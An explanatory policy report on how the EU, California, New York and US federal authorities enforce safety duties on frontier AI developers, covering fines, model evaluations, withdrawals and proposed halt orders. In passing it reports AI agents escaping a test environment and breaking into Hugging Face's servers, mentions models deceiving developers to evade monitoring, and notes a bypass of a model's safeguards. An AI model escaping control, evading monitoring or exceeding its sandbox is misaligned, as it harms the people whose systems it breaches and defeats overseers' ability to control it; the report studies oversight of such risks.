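# Enforcing Safety Duties on Frontier AI Developers

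## What must frontier AI developers do, and who checks?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The European Union and California now place safety duties on them, meaning legal obligations to assess, reduce, report or disclose serious risks from their models. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027.

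### Why the laws single out a few firms

Much of the case for special rules dates from 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. One of its examples was helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The paper argued that such abilities can appear unexpectedly and escape notice, that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and that models spread fast once they are out. Its definition covers models that could be dangerous, not only those already shown to be. If nobody can tell in advance which model will be dangerous, the rules have to apply before anyone has shown danger.

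Building a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so few firms do it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American companies at five to ten. They also point out that governments have few people with the technical skill to oversee this work, which is a reason to assign those people to the riskiest developers. California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, according to its findings in AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

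The EU, California and New York all use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to determine which developers their rules cover. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in its most capable class. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 and define a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the two states' duties apply only to these large developers.

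Training compute is a rough proxy for capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell short of a 10^26 threshold. Newer training methods, and giving a model more time to reason about each question, can raise capability without much extra training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather cover companies based on something like their total spending on AI research. The revenue test in the state laws is a small step in that direction, but it applies only to companies that already meet the compute test. California anticipated the problem by requiring a state department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

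### The European Union

The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and classes the most capable of them as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, summarizes the providers' duties in its guide to the Act. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds the safety duties, which apply only to models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, record and report serious incidents, and keep the models adequately secure against cyberattack.

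Providers also have procedural duties. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. It must answer the Commission's information requests without misleading it, and must give the Commission access to the model when it wants to evaluate it. These duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters.

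These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission alone enforces them, and its AI Office monitors compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

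Article 55 leaves much open, including how many evaluations are enough and how much security is required. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the detail. According to Reuters, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), thirteen independent experts drew up the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter describes practices for managing systemic risk, and a provider can rely on it to comply with the duties for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed any chapter when the Commission's powers took effect.

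Signing the Code mainly makes the regulator more predictable for a company. The Commission has stated that it will concentrate on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that they will enjoy "increased trust". But it has not promised them immunity, and the Future of Life Institute notes that following the Code creates no legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act but, as the Commission's *General FAQ* puts it, must demonstrate compliance "through other means".

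### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its central requirement is that every large frontier developer write, publish and comply with a safety framework, a policy setting out which risks the developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Several companies already had such policies. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its capability thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which someone would need to steal the model).

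SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

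In addition to the framework, a large developer that releases a new model must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers are liable to civil penalties, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

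New York copied much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The frameworks that the two states require are nearly identical, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls them identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But the statutory text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

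Other differences are larger. A developer in New York must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Large developers must also register, name their major owners and pay a share of the regulator's running costs. The regulator is a new office within the Department of Financial Services (DIGIT), and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the office's registration portal is already open. The office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, but the state's Attorney General brings the lawsuits over safety failures. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, will take effect at the start of 2027 and also require independent audits.

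### Disclosing, keeping promises and meeting standards

Most of these duties require a company to disclose information, follow its own safety framework, or meet a standard that someone else has set. The kind of duty determines what counts as a breach and what an authority has to prove.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons. The company falls behind schedule, tests the next model only in-house, and releases it.

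If the company's only duty is to disclose, it can skip the outside test without breaking the law. It breaks the law if it publishes no summary of its assessments, or if it claims that outsiders took part when they did not. Anyone can check online whether a report is missing, but proving that a report is false is much harder, because the evidence is in the company's internal records and both state laws excuse statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

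Because the company has a duty to follow its framework, skipping the test is itself a breach. The Attorney General has to show what the company promised and what it did, but not that the model was dangerous, which suits an authority with few technical staff. The weakness is that the company wrote the promise. If the framework had said that the company would seek outside advice "where appropriate", the same release would probably not have been a breach. A company may also weaken its framework later, provided that it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days. A firm that commits itself to something specific therefore runs a greater legal risk than one that stays vague. Publication discourages vagueness, since rivals, journalists and legislators can see when a framework is thin, but that pressure comes from the public rather than the law.

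An external standard applies regardless of what the company has promised, and its wording determines how hard a breach is to prove. If a rule requires an outside test before release, the authority only has to show that none was done. But if it requires "adequate" risk mitigation, the authority must argue that in-house testing was not good enough, when its opponents are the people who know the model best. Article 55 of the EU Act is mostly open-ended in this way, which is why the Code matters so much. Precise rules are easier to enforce, but AI changes so quickly that they may soon require the wrong test.

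Neither California nor New York has yet set a minimum level of safety that frameworks must reach. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would require DIGIT to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

### Making rules, supervising and enforcing

"Regulation" covers three jobs that different bodies can do. Rule-making sets what companies must do. Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who can demand non-public information and choose how to respond. Enforcement means establishing that a company broke a rule and imposing a consequence. Anderljung and colleagues similarly called for standard-setting, visibility into what developers are doing, and mechanisms to secure compliance.

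In the EU, legislators wrote the Act and outside experts drafted the Code, but the Commission both supervises the companies, through its AI Office, and decides whether to fine them. California separates these two jobs and provides for little supervision. Its Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the documents behind them, and the Attorney General steps in when something seems to have gone wrong. New York falls between the two, since its office can ask companies for more by writing new rules but must leave most penalties to the Attorney General.

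A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for another 38 staff in the 2027 budget.

### Needing information from the firm one may punish

Some authorities also hold severe powers, meaning powers that can threaten a developer's business. These are very large fines, market bans, the loss of a licence, and halt orders. A halt order is a binding order to stop releasing, offering, using or training a model, in whole or in part. The EU Act gives the Commission severe powers, since it can have a model withdrawn from the market and scale fines to a company's worldwide turnover. The penalties in the two state laws are at most $3 million per violation, which is a small sum for a large developer.

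A regulator needs to understand a model to use any such power well, but the developer knows far more about it. Part of this knowledge gap is in facts, such as test results, incident logs and internal warnings. The rest is in skill, because an official could have every test result and still be unable to tell whether the model is safe.

The central difficulty in enforcing these duties is that the regulator needs information from the firm it may have to punish. An engineer's frank memo about a model's failings is the document a supervisor would most like to read and also the best evidence against the company. The EU tries to deal with this by making it a separate offence to refuse information or give incomplete answers. That helps, but an official must already know a fair amount to notice that an answer is incomplete.

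In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident reports required by California's SB 53 may have been of little use here. Under that law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. On a plain reading, a break-in that hurts nobody is therefore reportable only if the model also deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

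The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, therefore had to demand information from OpenAI by subpoena, which the California Department of Justice announced at the end of September in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November Bonta sued under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he describes the company's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this, pointing to the technical report and the separate independent report that it published, and says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet tested the allegations. Bonta concedes in the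 filing that the true extent of the alleged violations is "unknown", in a passage the Associated Press quoted in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

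## What can the European Commission do to a developer that breaks the rules?

Unlike California's Attorney General, the European Commission can penalise a developer without going to court. It can demand documents, test a model, require changes to it, have it withdrawn from the EU market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company that objects must challenge the decision in court afterwards. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment that postponed other parts of the AI Act, did not delay these powers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

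*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's powers as a sequence of escalating steps. The Commission intends to use them roughly that way, but the Act seldom requires it to take one step before the next. By early December 2026 it had sent only information requests, although Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or the next (Newsit, *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*).

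### Dialogue

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In these dialogues, AI Office staff discuss with a provider how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, and press it to improve. The Office began holding them before it had any formal powers and expected to hold, if anything, more of them once it did. It would use the formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

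The Commission is unlikely to fine a company just for declining to join an informal dialogue. Article 53 obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission "as necessary", but no provision requires them to attend an informal meeting. The Commission is more likely to respond with a formal demand for information. Some of the first information requests, in August 2026, went to companies that had stayed out of the informal dialogues and had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

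The Act also provides for a more formal "structured dialogue". The AI Office may choose to open one before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. Inviting a developer to a structured dialogue restarts the Commission's time limit for imposing a fine, so the Commission does not lose time by talking first.

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology policy, described a similar sequence in November 2026. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told reporters that the Commission always starts with information requests and can also open investigations. None of this binds the Commission, which could skip the dialogue altogether in an emergency.

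### Information requests

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess its compliance. The Commission does not need to suspect a breach. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The provider "shall supply" the information. Its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

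A company that refuses a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover. This may not apply to every letter the AI Office sends. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request and must reply only to one made by formal decision. Mondaq describes the same distinction for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot made by the company that built the underlying model. A company need not answer a simple request about such a system, but risks a fine if its answer is incorrect or misleading.

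Article 91, which covers requests about the models themselves, does not distinguish between simple requests and requests by decision. It obliges the provider to answer, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. So a letter that relies on Article 91 and meets its formal requirements most likely binds the recipient, whatever its title. There is some room for argument because the Commission does make this distinction in practice, as reported in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. No court has ruled on the point, and a company that ignored a "simple" request would risk a very large fine.

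Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and written answers, but it cannot question employees or inspect offices. The law firm Orrick (2024) contrasts this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission can do both. If officials doubt what a provider tells them about a model, they can ask again or test the model.

### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, without waiting for an information request to fail. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the panel consists of 60 independent experts. In either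 case, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the Board's consent.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the provider must then give access to the model through an API (an interface that lets software query the model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording leaves much open to dispute, since a company could offer the interface its customers use and claim that this counts as access.

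*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains most of the rules on what the Commission can do. The Commission adopted these procedural rules under the Act, and they entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. This can include the source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission may also set minimum speeds and capacity so that a provider can't offer access too slow to be useful.

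Employee-level access matters because the public version of a model often has safeguards that block dangerous answers. Testing only that version shows how well the safeguards resist the attacks the evaluator tried, but it may not show what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights.

The Commission may also require the provider to disable logs that would record the evaluators' activity, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions as they came in, and prepare its defence or train the model to do better on them. But without logs, the provider may find it harder to spot mistakes in the testing.

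The Commission can have independent experts carry out the evaluation. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or choose other experts through an open call, which may also produce a standing list. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not say that such a contract automatically disqualifies an expert. Christoph considers the pool of qualified independent evaluators very thin, so an automatic ban might leave few people to choose from. The provider can object to an expert, giving reasons, but has no veto.

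The Commission can fine a provider up to the 3% maximum for refusing access, but it has no power to enter a data centre and connect to the model.

### Required measures and binding commitments

Article 93 allows the Commission to request changes "where necessary and appropriate". The Act calls these requests, but a provider that does not comply can face a fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists the available measures:

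- The Commission can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative.
- It can require a provider to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level.
- It can require a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it.

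The first item does not include Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission's clearest way to require better risk mitigation therefore requires an evaluation first, and a provider that denies access to its model may delay both the evaluation and a mitigation order.

Oddly, the strongest measure has no such precondition, so on the text alone the Commission could require a provider to withdraw a model without having evaluated it. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, supports this reading by describing market restrictions as one way of enforcing providers' obligations. Recitals are explanatory passages that help courts interpret the Act. The measure would still have to be necessary and appropriate, and if the provider sued, the Commission would probably have to explain why nothing milder would have worked.

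A withdrawal is a limited halt order. It applies only to the EU market, so the company could keep offering the model elsewhere, and Article 93 mentions neither training nor internal use. The Commission might argue that stopping internal use is a "mitigation measure", but nobody has tested this. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt that the Act covers the recent escapes from test environments. A Commission official said the Act could apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. A recall would also achieve little once the company has published the model's weights, because others would keep their copies.

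The provider of a model with systemic risk can sometimes avoid a formal request by offering commitments to reduce the risk during a structured dialogue over possible measures. The Commission may then make the commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to the EU competition law procedure that lets a company settle an investigation without a finding that it broke the law. The Commission gets a remedy designed by the people who know the model best, and gets it sooner than it could win a contested case. But the remedy may be weak, since those people also know which promises would burden them least. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them.

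Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen a case it closed by accepting commitments if the company breaks them, the measures prove ineffective, the company misled the Commission, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. It is less clear whether the Commission could fine a company simply for breaking a binding commitment. Article 101 penalises failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", and a company could argue that a commitment it offered was not one the Commission requested.

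### Interim measures

A dangerous model may be in use while the Commission evaluates it. Article 5 of the implementing regulation therefore allows the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, which means that the evidence so far points to a breach, although the Commission has not yet established one.

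If a provider did everything Article 55 requires and its model still turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would therefore have no infringement to find and would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

Interim measures also look more open to legal challenge than the other powers, because Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 do not mention them. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A company facing an interim ban could argue that the Commission had used procedural rules to give itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out how to do this quickly. If a court agreed with the Commission, a company that ignored the order would also risk a fine, because Article 101 covers measures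 under Article 93.

The regulation sets no maximum length for an interim measure and does not require the Commission to hear the company before imposing one. Orrick notes that providers generally have a right to be heard before the Commission takes a measure against them, except in emergencies.

### Fines

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on these models, fails to answer an information request properly, does not comply with a required measure, or denies access for an evaluation. The maximum fine in every case is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

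Some commentary, including Christoph, gives a lower maximum fine for obstruction of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million when a company does not comply with an information request or refuses access to a model. That figure is not in Article 101. It probably comes from Article 99, which sets that maximum for misleading national authorities under other parts of the Act.

The difference matters because the regulator depends on the company for its evidence. If the maximum fine for obstruction were only 1%, a company that had committed a serious breach might do better to withhold the proof and accept the smaller fine. With a single maximum of 3% for both, it cannot count on obstruction leading to a smaller fine. It may still withhold evidence in the hope that nobody notices, and even 3% may not be enough to deter a large developer.

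When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the company made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. This gives companies a further reason to sign the Code of Practice, although Article 101 does not specify how much signing would reduce a fine.

The Commission probably cannot impose periodic penalty payments, which grow with each day that a company fails to comply. The sentence in Article 101 that grants the power to impose penalties mentions only fines. The article refers to periodic penalty payments only once, in the sentence on how to set "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". The implementing regulation also refers to them, but only in its rules on time limits. It sets no rate, trigger or maximum for them, and an implementing regulation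 would be a weak basis for a new penalty anyway.

Daily penalties are particularly useful against a company that refuses to hand over what the Commission requests, because each day of delay costs it more. Without them, the Commission has to rely on a single fine that reflects how long the refusal lasted. A company with a lucrative model on the market might decide that the delay is worth the fine.

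### From first dialogue to court

In the earlier example, a developer promised outside tests of whether its models could help with biological weapons, but tested its latest model only in-house. Suppose the developer has signed the Code of Practice, has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, and released the model in the EU in March 2027.

In April, the AI Office raises the missing test in a technical compliance dialogue. The company replies that its own tests were just as good. If it had agreed to arrange an outside test quickly, the matter might well have ended there.

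In May, the Commission sends a request under Article 91 for the test results and the internal discussion of the decision. The company sends the results but withholds a memo in which an engineer warned that the tests were too easy. An employee then reports the memo through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. The company has probably committed a second breach, which is much easier to prove than the first. The Commission only needs to show that its request covered the memo and that the company intentionally or negligently left it out. To punish the skipped test, the Commission has to argue over the open-ended wording of Article 55.

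The AI Office still does not know whether the model is dangerous. In July, after consulting the AI Board, it appoints independent experts and demands employee-level access with logging switched off. The experts find that the model gives useful help with a step that the in-house tests did not cover. If they also found signs that people were already exploiting that help, the Commission could consider an interim ban.

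In September, the AI Office opens a structured dialogue. The company could offer to restrict the relevant abilities to vetted users and to have outsiders test its next model before release. If the Commission made these commitments binding, it could declare no further grounds for action, and the company would probably avoid a fine. But the company refuses because outside testing would delay its next release. The Commission then requires it to restrict those abilities, and the company complies.

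Although the company is now complying, the Commission opens proceedings in November over the skipped test and the withheld memo, and later sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence, and can ask for more time. Only at this stage can it see the Commission's file. It receives the documents cited in the findings, with confidential details removed, while its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file under strict confidentiality terms. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case. A case can begin with a complaint from a business that builds on the model, under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and the Commission must then hear that business before closing the case.

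If the Commission decides to impose a fine, the maximum is €600 million, which is 3% of €20 billion, assuming that turnover has not changed. Article 101 does not specify whether two breaches in the same case would each have their own maximum. The Commission must impose a fine within five years of each breach, or of its end if the breach is continuing. The five years start again with each information request, access request, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission therefore has ample time, but no rule obliges it to decide quickly.

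The company can then sue in the EU's General Court, and either side can appeal that court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, so they can cancel, reduce or increase it. The time limit for imposing a fine stops running while the case is before the courts. If the company wins because of a procedural mistake, the Commission may still have time to correct the mistake and fine it again. If the fine stands, the Commission has five years to collect it after the decision becomes final, with extensions if the company gets time to pay.

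A lawsuit against a withdrawal order would be more urgent, because the company would have to keep its model off the market during the case unless it persuaded a judge to suspend the order. Under the EU treaties, a legal challenge does not automatically suspend a Commission decision.

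## What can authorities in the United States and other countries do?

No American authority has as wide a range of powers as the European Commission. California and New York can penalise a frontier developer for a safety failure only by suing it, and Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Yet in June 2026 a federal order, issued under export rules that Congress wrote for other purposes, led Anthropic to take two of its models offline.

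### State penalties

California's Attorney General can ask a court to impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), the penalties cover missing documents, forbidden statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own safety framework. The amount depends on how severe the violation is.

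New York's RAISE Act will penalise the same failures, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developer in the earlier example, which promised outside tests, skipped them and released its model anyway, faced a maximum fine of €600 million in the EU. In California the maximum would be $1 million for breaking the framework, and another $1 million if the company also published a report claiming that outsiders took part. If a New York court treated the second of these breaches as a later violation, the maximum there would be $4 million, which is less than two hours' revenue for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

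Neither law lets an official halt a model. New York's comes closest. According to the text from the New York State Senate, it bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless the developer has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not safety, and the penalty for a missing or false one is $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, according to National Law Review.

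A court order would worry a developer more than a fine. The RAISE Act itself provides only for monetary penalties, but it leaves other legal remedies in place. An older New York statute, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, lets the state's Attorney General seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly breaks the law. A developer that kept operating without a disclosure statement, or kept ignoring its own framework, might therefore face an injunction.

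New York has started staffing its oversight of AI developers. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports a $10.4 million budget to implement the Act and names the oversight office's first employee, a former general counsel and head of compliance at a company that sells AI compliance software. The state's Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

### Consumer-protection law

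State attorneys general can also use laws that aren't specific to AI. California's Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta partly relies on against OpenAI, covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but a court may count violations by the number of people affected, and it can also order the company to change its practices. Most states have a similar statute.

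These laws work best against deception. If the developer in the example told customers that outsiders had tested its model, the state would have a fairly ordinary false advertising case. If the developer had made no promises and misled nobody, the state would have to argue that releasing the model was "unfair", and courts have little experience deciding when releasing a poorly tested AI model is unfair.

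The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has similar authority nationwide. It can compel companies to hand over documents, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. An order can also require a company to delete a model. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models it had built with its users' photos. No frontier developer has yet had to delete a model this way, and the FTC would first need to connect the model to an unfair or deceptive practice.

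### Older federal powers

The Department of Commerce can require a licence to export a technology, and under its rules, giving a foreign national access to the technology inside the United States can count as an export. On 12 June 2026, it applied this power to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. The order required Anthropic to suspend use by all foreign nationals, including its own employees (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for its customers. A report of a way around Fable's safeguards had prompted the order, and CNN traced that report to Amazon.

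Commerce lifted the last of the restrictions on 30 June. In return, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, a New York Times report, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols and standards for these and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Without using an AI safety law, Commerce had obtained in under three weeks roughly what the European Commission would seek through a structured dialogue.

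Few legal checks apply to this power. Commerce did not need a judge's approval first, and the export-control statute exempts such decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court, so a company would need other grounds, such as constitutional ones. But the power depends on foreign access and national security, so it is much better suited to restricting a model that could help a hostile state than one that might escape its developer's control while American staff were testing it.

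Federal officials have other powers over developers. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can limit federal agencies' use of its products, and Anthropic sued. President Biden's administration used the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies in emergencies, to make developers report large training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025.

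The government also makes voluntary requests of developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, and Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was still urging the White House to publish the framework for these reviews (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). ARI's policy blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, describes the administration as regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A company can legally refuse such a request, but since June it has known that Commerce can impose export controls if its model worries the government.

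### Proposals for new powers

No legislature has enacted any of the proposals below. Federal bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and New York's lapse at the end of 2026, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

In June 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office released *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft that invites comments and has no formal status in Congress. Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in the House in July, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* describe the AI Kill Switch Act, which House members Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July.

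In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. A year later, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader bill but had not published a text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

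ARI's blueprint and a bill Anthropic is lobbying for are both proposals from outside government. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes the bill, based on reporting by Politico. In New York, two legislators proposed the RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers action | Most severe sanction |
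|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act 2.0 | The state's oversight office, DIGIT, limits computing; a court orders halts | A need to reduce catastrophic risk; dangerous activity | Halt order; fines of up to $3 million a day |
| Frontier Act | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspension of development; civil or criminal penalties for disobeying |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A system that officials judge capable of catastrophic harm | Shutdown; up to $20 million a day for disobeying |
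| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy runs the tests | Release without taking part in federal testing | Ban on release; at least $1 million a day |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Federal government, with a challenge in court | A model that the government judges unsafe | Blocked release |
| ARI blueprint | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Present or imminent severe harm | Halt to development, internal use or release; recall |
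| Anthropic's proposal | A federal judge, after Commerce brings evidence | Risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Blocked release |

The proposals differ most over how much an official may do before involving a judge. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but all three serve under the same president. Under Anthropic's proposal, the Commerce Department could not stop a release on its own. An independent evaluator would have 72 hours to report a danger, and the department would then have to take its evidence to the federal district court in Washington, DC.

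ARI's blueprint combines the two approaches. A named senior official could issue an order that took effect immediately but lapsed after 72 hours unless the government petitioned a court to extend it. The order would stay in force during the court's expedited review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm.

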